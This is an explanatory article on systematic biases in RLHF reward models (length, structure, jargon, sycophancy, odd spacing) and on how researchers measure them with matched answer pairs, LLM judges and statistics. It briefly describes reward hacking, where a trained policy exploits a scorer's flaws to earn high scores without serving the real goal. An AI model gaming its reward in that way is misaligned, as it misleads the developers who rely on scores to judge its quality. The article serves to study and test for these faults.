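# Systematic biases of reward models and their use as test categories in red-teaming

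## Reward models and what counts as a bias in one

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Training a chatbot to give answers that people like takes far more judgments than people can supply, so developers collect a limited set of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use the model to score later answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy.

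Some of the mistakes that reward models make follow a pattern. Researchers have found reward models that favour long answers, confident answers, answers that agree with the user and answers full of bold text, even when these features did not improve the answer. A policy trained against such a model can pick up the same habits. Developers who know these patterns can test a new reward model for them before training starts, which is a form of red-teaming (a deliberate hunt for a system's faults). Identifying these biases requires a way to tell a faulty preference from a sound one, which is harder than it may seem.

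### From comparisons to scores

The training data is a set of comparisons. A labeller sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually discard that detail and keep only which answer the labeller preferred (Lambert's 2026 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

To turn wins into scores, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and that item 1 beats item 2 with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. If we write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, the formula becomes

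$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred to answer 2}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Suppose answer 1 scores 0.41 higher than answer 2. Then $e^{-0.41}$ is about 0.66, and $1/1.66$ is about 0.60, so the reward model in effect predicts that a labeller would pick answer 1 about 60% of the time. A gap of 2.5 corresponds to about 92%. Adding 100 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a developer can interpret the gap between two scores but not a single score on its own.

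Most reward models start life as ordinary language models. The developer attaches a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number, then adjusts the weights to minimise the loss

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

over all the comparisons. If the labeller's choice scores 0.41 above the other answer, that pair contributes a loss of 0.51. If it scores 0.41 below, the loss is 0.92. Nothing in this expression refers to the labeller's reasons. If the chosen answers in the data happen to run longer than the rejected ones, giving points for length lowers the loss, whether or not any labeller cared about length.

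### Three kinds of scorer

The model just described is a scalar reward model. It takes one answer at a time and returns one number, so the order in which a developer submits two answers doesn't affect their scores. This is the most common kind, and "reward model" on its own means this one.

A pairwise preference model takes two answers together as input and predicts which is better, sometimes as a probability. It cannot score a single answer. Because one answer has to come first in the input, the order can affect the prediction.

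An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that is given written instructions to grade an answer or choose between two, without special training. When developers use its verdicts to train another model, they also call it a generative reward model. Lambert reprints a widely used judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which instructs the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The prompt's writers evidently expected these factors to bias judges. Lambert also notes that generative reward models tend to score lower than scalar reward models on benchmarks built to test reward models, though judges have become a standard tool for evaluating chatbots.

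### What the scores are used for

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, repeating this over many prompts. A penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the original model limits the process at least partly.

Best-of-N selection is simpler and does not change the weights. It samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the first one wins. If the third answer also has an irrelevant feature that the reward model values at 0.41, its score rises to 0.91 and it wins instead. Selection always takes the top score, however small the lead, even though a gap of 0.41 corresponds to a preference of only 60% to 40%.

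Both uses can exploit the scorer's weak points, which leads to reward hacking. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) describes this as optimising an imperfect proxy for the true goal in a way that leads to poor performance on the goal itself. Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward earns higher scores on new prompts too, but those scores don't fully reflect the true goal.

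In one experiment, researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the two. Both reward models' scores rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the reward model used for optimisation stopped carrying over to the other. This check works well for finding quirks peculiar to a single reward model. It would probably miss a bias present in both halves of the data, since both models would reward it. Finding that kind of bias requires a standard from outside the data.

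### A two-part test for bias

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, supply such a standard and build it into their definition. They take a feature that an answer may or may not have, such as a bulleted list, and compare answers with the feature to near-identical answers without it. (Language models write these matched pairs; how well that works is a question about measurement.) The feature counts as a bias if two conditions hold:

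- The reward model gives the versions with the feature a higher score on average. In their notation, $R(A) > 0$, where $R(A)$ is the mean score difference for feature $A$.
- A trusted judge likes the versions with the feature less. In notation, $J(A) < 0.5$, where $J(A)$ is the feature's win rate, with a tie counting as half a win.

To say that a reward model "prefers" a feature is shorthand for the first condition and implies nothing about wants. The judge in their experiments was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, an open-weight model that led a major reward-model leaderboard at the time. On prompts that asked for the assistant's opinion of political events or figures, their automated search moved through four related features:

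| Feature | Mean score difference | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

Typing errors and doubled words don't count as biases, because the reward model and the judge both penalize them. The two spacing features do count. Triple spaces raise the reward model's score by 0.41 points, equivalent to the 60% in the worked case above, but the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

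$R(A)$ averages the score gaps, whereas $J(A)$ counts wins. A reward model could therefore meet the condition on $R(A)$ because of a few very large gaps, even if the feature lowered the score in most pairs.

Every reward model ranks some pairs wrongly. Random errors fall in both directions, so they mostly cancel out in the average and $R(A)$ stays near zero. It will rarely be exactly zero in a finite sample, so Wang and colleagues also require both conditions to pass a significance test, corrected for the number of features tested. Of the 17 candidates that reached their final test set, 10 passed for both the reward model and the judge.

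A plausible explanation of why an answer scored well still has to be tested. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to explain why a reward model had scored one answer above another, then checked each explanation by editing the answers. Adding the named feature to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. Across three reward models, only 38 to 48% of the best explainers' explanations passed both checks.

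An attacker may find an odd string that earns a huge score on one prompt. Such an adversarial example is a fault worth fixing, but it predicts little about how the reward model scores other answers. A bias can be described in plain words that anyone can apply to a new prompt. It may hold only for some kinds of prompt, so a claim of bias needs to state which kind it covers. Skywork-V2-8B, for example, strongly favoured lists when users asked for a how-to guide but showed no such preference on a broad mix of prompts.

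Some of a reward model's preferences are legitimate. Numbered steps may well make a how-to guide easier to follow, in which case the reward model should score lists higher. The judge's condition keeps such preferences from being counted as biases, but it also introduces difficulties.

### Extra length that carries information

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes length bias as high scores for long answers regardless of how helpful they are, and measures length in characters. The description is sensible, but a character count does not distinguish padding from useful content. For example, if one answer gives a drug's dose and another gives the dose plus a warning about a dangerous interaction, the second is longer and better, and a reward model should score it higher.

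The two-part test handles this only if the feature is specified narrowly enough. If the feature is "longer", the pairs will mix useful additions with filler. The judge will prefer the longer response in some pairs and the shorter one in others, so its win rate may land near 0.5, and we would learn very little from it. The test can handle "longer, with no new information".

Fein and colleagues avoid the problem by not using a judge. They take grade-school maths questions with known answers and compare three responses to each: a concise correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words), and a correct one that a language model has made wordier (477 words). An unbiased reward model should pick the correct response over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is short or long. Their standard rules out length changing the model's choice when correctness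 stays the same, but they say explicitly that they are not asking for neutrality about length in general.

I think this is the cleanest standard available, but it applies only to questions with checkable answers, which excludes tasks like writing a condolence letter.

### Features that raters themselves like

Lambert observes that average users often prefer longer, more complete answers to terse ones, perhaps because length seems thorough to someone judging quickly. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), on disagreement among human labellers, adds that pairwise comparison tends to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers. A reward model that rewards an assertive tone may therefore have accurately learned the raters' preferences from its training data.

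Whether this preference for assertive answers is a bias depends on the standard. It is not a bias if the standard is what raters choose, but it is one if the standard is correctness, at least where the assertive answer is wrong. The formula cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about whether a reward model should predict people's choices or identify the answers that serve them.

Reward models show biases even by the more lenient standard of agreement with human raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' preferences with the majority vote of three human judgements per example, looking at length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models favoured these features, and their preferences differed substantially from the human votes. A reward model can therefore be biased towards a feature that human raters also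 like.

Human votes are a noisy standard, as that paper acknowledges about its own labels. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), annotators disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of pairs, not counting cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Dismissing a few careless workers wouldn't fix this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets of human preference scores and found that the typical annotator was routinely inconsistent across similar prompts. A win rate of 0.03 can withstand a good deal of this noise, but one of 0.47 probably can't, and a different panel of raters might put it on the other side of the line.

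### An LLM judge as the standard

Wang and colleagues use a language model as the judge because human verdicts are expensive. They expect the choice of judge to matter little if it is capable and broadly shares human values, and they print sample pairs so that readers can check its verdicts. Probably no one would dispute the verdict on triple spaces, but some of the other candidate biases are less clear-cut. One is suggesting that the user speak to a mental health professional if a topic is causing distress, on prompts where the user wants a conspiracy theory confirmed. In one printed pair, the original answer is a bare refusal and the rewritten one adds that suggestion. Readers will disagree about whether the addition is patronising or kind.

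They also say their method works for any two models, even if neither is strictly better. If so, the test detects disagreement between two scorers, and the researcher attributes the "bias" to whichever one they trust less.

This matters more because LLM judges have these faults too. Lambert recounts that two judge-based evaluations, AlpacaEval and WildBench, added corrections for length because models trained to score well with judges so often won by being wordy. A biased judge can cause two kinds of error in the two-part test. If it unfairly marks down a feature, the test will report a harmless preference as a bias. Wang and colleagues guard against this with a final manual check that drops candidates people would not find undesirable. If the judge instead shares the reward model's weakness, the feature's win rate under the judge rises above 0.5, and the search discards the candidate before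 any person sees it.

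## Measuring one bias with matched pairs of answers

Wang and colleagues measure bias with matched pairs of answers. They also define bias strength for ordinary answers, but drop that definition because it is too hard to compute. The simplest test for a length bias would be to check whether longer answers score higher in a large sample of ordinary answers, but this correlation can't isolate the effect of length because long answers often contain more facts and headings too. Even a large sample may also include almost no answers with a rare feature, such as triple spaces between words.

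### One probe, step by step

A probe starts with a prompt, which researchers can generate or take from real users. Wang and colleagues generated theirs because they found it hard to sort public chat logs into clean topics. They wrote 20 topics by hand, had one language model brainstorm situations under each topic, and had another write user prompts for each situation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used real questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, for three of its five features. Sycophancy needed different prompts, because a model can only agree with a user who has expressed an opinion, so the researchers generated questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

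Next, a language model writes a base answer. Wang and colleagues used six open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, so that the result does not depend on one model's writing style.

A second language model then rewrites the base answer to add the feature. For the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?", a base answer might mention healthy blood pressure and body weight. The jargon version in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* has "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "BMI normalization" instead. Wang and colleagues instruct the rewriter to make minimal edits, to keep the length, style and tone, and not to correct any mistakes. The last instruction matters because if the rewriter corrects an error while adding jargon, the new version deserves a higher score, and the increase will look like an effect of the jargon.

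The fourth step is to check the rewrite. Wang and colleagues ran three checks:

- A language model decided whether each rewritten answer really had the feature. For 16 of their 17 candidate biases, at least 91.8% did. The exception was a request for long, multi-sentence bullets, at 77.3%.
- A language model graded each pair from 1 to 10 on how little else had changed. Most pairs got a 9 or a 10.
- A language model looked at unlabelled pairs and guessed the feature. Its guesses mostly matched the real one.

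These results are encouraging, but GPT-5 mini did the checking for the first two and was also one of the rewriters, so it was partly checking its own rewrites.

Finally, the reward model scores both versions. The difference between the two scores is the gap for that pair, and the average gap over all pairs is the bias strength, $R(A)$ in the two-part test.

Most of Wang and colleagues' base answers lacked the feature, so they used the original as one half of the pair and needed only one rewrite. This shortcut works less well when the feature is common. About a third of the original answers to the conspiracy-theory prompts already praised the user's vigilance, and adding praise to an answer that already has it will produce a gap near zero and pull the average down.

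Researchers can also build matched pairs from templates, without a rewriter. To test for a bias against hedging, Fein and colleagues put the same answer into two fixed sentences, one of which opens with an admission of doubt, so nothing else can change by accident. However, the answers are stilted, and results from such templates may not carry over to ordinary chat.

### From score gaps to a measure

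The strength of a bias is measured in the units of the reward model's score. When Wang and colleagues added invented but plausible details to answers about events that never happened, Skywork-V2-8B's score rose by an average of 2.52 ± 0.51. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 2.52 predicts that the answer with the added details is preferred about 93% of the time.

Not every scorer uses that scale, however, and some spread their scores much more widely than others. Comparing a gap of 0.41 on one with a gap of 0.41 on another may therefore be meaningless. The usual remedy is a standardised effect size, Cohen's $d$, which divides the mean gap by a standard deviation:

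$$d = \frac{\bar g}{s_g},$$

where $\bar g$ is the mean gap and $s_g$ is the standard deviation of the gaps. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Some researchers divide by the spread of the raw scores instead, which answers a different question (how big the bias is next to ordinary differences between answers) and can give a very different number. A reported $d$ is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which spread was used.

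Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the mean gap is 0.41 and the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5. Then $d$ is 0.41/1.5, or about 0.27, a smallish effect. How sure can the tester be that it isn't zero? The 95% margin of error is

$$\pm\, t \cdot \frac{s_g}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $t$ is a multiplier that is close to 2 for large samples and grows quickly for tiny ones. With 240 pairs the margin is about ±0.19, so the true gap plausibly lies between 0.22 and 0.60. With 3 pairs the multiplier is 4.3 and the margin is about ±3.7, so the same average of 0.41 is compatible with a strong bias in either direction. It takes roughly 55 pairs before the margin shrinks below 0.41.

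This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 240 pairs come from 80 answers, each rewritten by three models, pairs from the same answer are not independent, and in the worst case the margin is closer to the one for 80 pairs (about ±0.33).

A win rate ignores the size of the gaps, so it can indicate a bias in the opposite direction from bias strength. If one pair in five has a gap of +6 and the other four have gaps of −0.5, the bias strength is +0.8 but the win rate is 20%. Which measure matters more depends on how the reward model is used, because best-of-N selection depends only on which answer ranks first, while a reinforcement learning algorithm may also respond to the size of the scores.

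*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* calls the reward model's win rate "skew", and adds a second rate that brings in human votes. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most human raters preferred the version with the feature in pair $i$, and 0 otherwise. With $g_i$ as the gap for that pair,

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(g_i > 0), \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|\,\mathbb{1}(g_i > 0) - h_i\,\bigr|.$$

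The symbol $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it isn't. Miscalibration is thus the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority disagree. The two could each favour lists in half of the pairs and still disagree on every pair, if they favoured them in opposite halves.

The accuracy gap is the reward model's accuracy when the correct answer has the feature minus its accuracy when the correct answer lacks it, with the incorrect answer left unchanged. It requires no human votes because it uses questions with known answers, as in the maths test of Fein and colleagues. An AllenAI reward model they tested picked the correct answer 81.2% of the time when that answer was concise and 56.2% when it was wordy, so the gap for wordiness was −25 points.

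| Measure | How to calculate it | Value if there is no bias | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias strength | Mean score gap | 0 | Scales differ between scorers, and a few huge gaps can dominate |
| Cohen's $d$ | Mean gap divided by a standard deviation | 0 | Depends on which standard deviation the researcher picks |
| Win rate, or skew | Share of pairs in which the version with the feature wins | 50%, or the human rate | Ignores the size of the gaps |
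| Miscalibration | Share of pairs on which scorer and human majority disagree | 0% | Needs human votes, which are noisy |
| Accuracy gap | Accuracy with the feature on the correct answer, minus accuracy without it | 0 points | Needs questions with known answers |

The accuracy gap and miscalibration have a standard built in, but the measures in the first two rows still need a separate one, such as the judge in the two-part test. So does the win rate when the tester compares it with 50%.

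### Five features against human votes

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applies the same procedure to five features: length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). The study used 100 prompts for each feature. The prompts for vagueness were questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly a bad one.

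They tested four reward models and three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also looked for the origins of the biases in the Skywork preference dataset, on which all four reward models were trained.

Overall, the models' preferences went against the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The skew above 60% in the paper's summary is also an overall figure and doesn't hold for every feature. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, the longer version 60.1% and the jargon version 47.5%.

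The human votes show that jargon is a more serious problem than structure, although those three numbers alone suggest the opposite. People chose the structured versions about as often as the reward models did, and miscalibration for structure was only around 15%. But people chose the jargon versions just 20.9% of the time, so the reward models' skew for jargon was far too high even though it was below one half, and miscalibration was above 50%. Length was in between, with a human rate of 33.7% and a reward model rate of 60.1%.

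The miscalibration figures depend on how lopsided the votes are. A reward model that picked the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time would disagree with the human majority on about 49% of pairs. The measured rate was slightly worse than that, so the reward models' choices gave essentially no information about the pairs in which people would accept the jargon. Most of the apparent agreement on structure comes from both sides nearly always choosing the list. Two scorers that each favoured lists 89.5% of the time, independently, would disagree on only 19% of pairs.

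The human labels are also less reliable for some features than for others. The paper reports an agreement rate in which a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so the rate can't fall below 67%. For length it was 71.9%, which means the vote was unanimous on about 16% of pairs. Three raters choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous 25% of the time, though these raters could also answer "tie", which makes unanimity rarer. The majority label for length is therefore unreliable, and some of the miscalibration on length is probably due to noise in the votes.

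Agreement on vagueness was much higher, at 85.7%, which means the votes were unanimous about 57% of the time. However, the paper's own authors did the voting, because the questions needed specialist knowledge. They knew what the study was about, and vagueness is one of the two features with the highest miscalibration. Votes from outside experts would make the vagueness result more convincing.

### Rewrites that change more than one feature

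All of these measures assume that the two answers differ in only one respect, but published examples show that this is hard to achieve. In the length example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the short answer lists the benefits of exercise in a sentence. The long one adds jogging and cycling, a figure of 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol, which also make it more specific and more technical. In the paper's main example of vagueness, the specific answer is in prose and the vague one is largely a series of labelled points. These reward models strongly favour structure, so part of the preference for the vague answer could be a preference for its layout.

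Even a minimal edit can change an answer's length along with the feature being tested. One of Wang and colleagues' candidate features, for prompts asking for help with bad behaviour, was describing the mistakes that get people caught. In one printed pair, the original is a five-word refusal and the rewrite has 29 words. The rewriter was instructed to keep the length roughly the same, but adding a sentence to a one-sentence answer necessarily makes it longer. To separate the two effects, a tester could add an equally long sentence of harmless filler to another copy of the original and compare that with the original too.

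The rewriting instructions can also contain errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* prints its rewriting prompts, and the one for removing structure is identical to the one for removing flattery. This is presumably a mistake in the appendix, but if the researchers used that prompt, their "unstructured" answers kept their lists.

A subtler problem is that every rewriter has its own style. It may use certain words more often or smooth out clumsy sentences, whatever feature it has been asked to add. If the reward model gives that style higher scores, every feature the rewriter adds will appear to raise the score. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, GPT-4o wrote all the base answers and all the rewrites, and was also one of the three LLM judges.

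Wang and colleagues use three rewriters from different companies for their final tests: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They count a bias as real only if it appears with at least two of the three. To check this, they run a significance test for each rewriter, take the middle of the three p-values and double it. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if there were no bias.) If the three are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.2, the combined value is 0.006, and the finding holds despite the third result. If they are 0.001, 0.1 and 0.2, the combined value is 0.2 and the finding fails. This method guards well against the quirks of one rewriter, but not against a tendency that all three share. Wang and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that a feature is fully separate from everything else that changed.

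### Scores that move under harmless rewording

A paraphrase that fully preserves meaning can still change a reward model's score. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took the prompts and answer pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer, and altered them in 28 ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better. They then measured how far accuracy fell on the altered pairs for ten leading reward models, seven scalar and three generative.

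The results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an earlier relative of the model that Wang and colleagues studied, show the range:

| Change to the input | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation marks | 92% | 91% |
| One word deleted from the prompt and from each answer | 91% | 89% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% | 75% |
| Answer formats swapped in maths solutions | 95% | 73% |
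| Letters replaced by lookalike characters | 90% | 59% |
| "# bad" after each line of the correct code, "# good" after each line of the wrong code | 93% | 22% |

The last change is a deliberate trick, so a low score on it is not very surprising. The paraphrase result is more worrying for anyone who builds matched pairs, because paraphrasing is close to what a rewriter does all the time. Three of the four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were among the ten scorers, and paraphrasing lowered each one's score by 14 to 16 points.

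These figures may overstate the problem for matched pairs. Wu and colleagues paraphrased the prompt as well as the answers, while a matched pair keeps the prompt fixed. They also had a language model write the paraphrases and checked only a small sample by hand, so some of the drop may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning.

In another respect, the figures understate the bias. Wu and colleagues changed both answers in the same way, and a score shift that is equal for both doesn't affect their ranking. A reward model could add a full point to both answers for odd spacing without losing accuracy. In a matched pair, only one answer has the odd spacing, so the extra point would show up in the score difference. Wu and colleagues found that some changes hardly affected accuracy but moved the raw scores a great deal.

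The score gap in a matched pair is the sum of the feature's effect and the effect of being rewritten at all. If rewriting raises scores as often as it lowers them, it adds noise that averages out over more pairs, but if it moves scores mostly in one direction, adding pairs won't remove the error. A tester can't tell from Wu and colleagues' accuracy figures which of these happens for a given rewriter, and so has to measure it.

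To control for this, the tester asks the same rewriter for a third version, a neutral rewrite that changes the wording about as much but leaves the feature out. Suppose (again with invented numbers) the original scores 3.0 on average, the neutral rewrite 3.3 and the version with jargon 3.7. The jargon version scores 0.7 higher than the original but only 0.4 higher than the neutral rewrite, and 0.4 is the better estimate of the jargon's own effect on the score. If the neutral rewrite had also scored 3.7, the apparent jargon bias would have been a preference for the rewriter's prose.

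*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses a similar method called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). A language model first rewrites the original answer to add the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. The study compares these two rewrites with each other, so both answers in each pair have been through the rewriter. This is better than pairing a rewrite with the untouched original because it should remove much of the rewriter's general influence.

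But the rewrite that removes a feature may end up plainer or shorter than the original answer, because the instruction for removing jargon is to use simple language that a non-expert can easily understand, and the one for removing length is to make the answer shorter. The gap is then between an answer with a lot of jargon and one with unusually little, which exaggerates the effect of adding jargon to an ordinary answer. A neutral rewrite avoids this problem, but only if the rewriter leaves the feature untouched, which the tester should check as with any other rewrite.

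### A panel of five reward models

A probe on one reward model gives a result about that model. Fein and colleagues ran theirs on five:

- Three come from Skywork's V2 series. Skywork trained them in the same way but started from different language models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 8 billion and Qwen3 with 0.6 billion. The first is the model that Wang and colleagues call Skywork-V2-8B.
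- One comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), a non-profit laboratory, and also starts from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.
- One is a 2023 model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. It starts from DeBERTa, an older kind of language model that reads text but doesn't generate it.

If the three Skywork models differ on a bias, the starting model is a likely cause, since their training was the same. If the Skywork and AllenAI models built on Llama differ, the training is the more likely cause. Agreement among the three Skywork models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may all have inherited the same fault from their shared training.

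For most of their tests, Fein and colleagues used four sets of questions with known answers:

| Dataset | Content | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths, in a multiple-choice version | 7,468 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects | 13,542 |
| BigBench | 18 varied multiple-choice tasks | 5,567 |
| PlausibleQA | Factual questions, each with the three most plausible wrong answers | 738 |

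They picked datasets on which current reward models are reasonably accurate but not close to perfect. A bias has little room to affect the accuracy gap if the model is always right, and it can't make the model's choices much less accurate if the model is already guessing. The DeBERTa model is a borderline case because it chose the correct concise maths answer 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. A change in its accuracy on maths therefore mostly reflects its preference for the feature itself.

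Dataset size also matters, because smaller datasets have larger margins of error. At 70% accuracy, the margin is about ±0.8 points on MMLU and about ±3.3 points on PlausibleQA, so a two-point gap would be solid evidence on MMLU but very weak evidence on PlausibleQA.

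## Length

Length bias is the effect of extra words on a reward model's score when an answer's correctness and content stay the same. If $a$ is an answer and $a^{+}$ is a padded version that makes exactly the same claims, the tester measures the gap $r(a^{+}) - r(a)$. A positive gap means that padding raises the score, which is the form of length bias researchers noticed first. The gap can also be negative. A small penalty for padding is defensible, since most readers would rather skip the filler, but a large one can push a correct answer below a wrong one.

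### Extra words and extra information

Long answers rarely consist of padding alone, so a reward model that favours them may be responding to what they contain. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose splitting an answer's quality $Q$ into two parts:

$$Q \propto D + H.$$

$D$ is desirability, the probability that an evaluator accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness and consistency, not on length. $H$ is information mass, estimated with conditional entropy (roughly, how much of the answer the prompt leaves open), and it usually grows with length. Fein and colleagues describe $H$ as information density, which is not quite the same, because pasting an answer three times leaves its information mass unchanged but cuts its density to a third.

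Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval. Answers repeated three times lost to the originals more often than they won, and so did answers that rambled into unrelated details. When GPT-4 was told to write a detailed answer, the result beat its ordinary answer 65.8% of the time, while a concise answer won only 16.0% of the time. The judge seems to have rewarded information rather than length alone.

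Hu and colleagues also scored the concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models. The average scores were 1.16, 3.23 and 4.09 respectively, and all ten models scored the concise answers lowest and the detailed ones highest. Hu and colleagues call this length bias, but by their own split the result is weak evidence of it, because the detailed answers contain more information as well as more words. The tripled answers would make a better test, since they add only words.

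Information mass also does not depend on whether a claim is true. An invented statistic adds to $H$ just as a real one does, so only $D$ can penalize it. A reward model can easily fail to apply that penalty, as Skywork-V2-8B did when it gave higher scores to answers with invented details.

### Reward models in 2023

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the classic study of length bias. It trained reward models on three preference datasets, used each reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy, and measured how much of the improvement came from longer answers.

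| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human labellers | Upvotes on a technical forum | A language model told to write good and bad answers |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between score and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
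| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The share of the gain not due to length was estimated by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, this share was close to zero. It was higher on Stack, which may be partly because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

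In a well-known experiment, *A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF* replaced the learned reward model with the formula $1 - |\text{length}/L - 1|$, where $L$ is a target length. With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1 and one of 78 tokens scores 0.5. Policies trained on this formula did about as well as those trained on a reward model.

Length may not have been all that mattered. Language models did the judging, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may favour length themselves. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer answers (141 tokens) but won only 48% of the time, so training on length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues guess that the penalty for drifting from the original model ruled out repetition, so the policy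 had to become more descriptive to write longer answers.

The datasets favoured longer answers only mildly, yet the reward models' scores followed length closely. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair over several passes through the data. They found that the models learned length, the easy part of the data, and little else. On most pairs, the gap between the two answers' scores stayed near zero. Where the gap was large, the longer answer was usually the preferred one, and the models' confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred.

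Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often had mixed results. On WebGPT it lowered the correlation from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. It worked better to add pairs in which an answer to the right prompt beats an answer to some other prompt. This lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets without any loss of accuracy.

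Newer reward models show a much weaker correlation between length and reward. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and measured the correlation within each prompt. It was between −0.06 and 0.13 for the four newer models they tested. Some of the difference from the 2023 results comes from the set-up, because the older DeBERTa model reached only 0.17 on these prompts.

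Studies that pool answers from many prompts can make length bias look worse. On the same AlpacaEval answers, Fein and colleagues found that the average size of the correlation between length and score was 0.10 within prompts and 0.32 when pooled. If prompts that call for long answers also draw high scores, the pooled correlation rises even when the reward model doesn't favour longer answers to the same prompt. Only the within-prompt correlation matters for best-of-N selection.

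### Right and wrong maths answers at two lengths

Fein and colleagues test length against correctness directly in a maths experiment. Each question has a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a verbose correct one (477), all written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model attempted each question 100 times, and the researchers checked the results and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. They then told the same model to rewrite the correct one at two to three times the length, with more explanation and context but the same final answer.

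Each reward model then chose between the incorrect solution and one of the two correct ones:

| Reward model | Picks the concise correct answer | Picks the verbose correct answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
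| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa shows the familiar bias toward longer solutions. It cannot distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when the two are about equally long, but it usually picks the correct one when that one is much longer. The other four models penalize length. The AllenAI model prefers the incorrect solution more than twice as often when the correct one is verbose. All four still pick the verbose correct solution more often than not, so the length penalty overrides correctness on a minority of questions.

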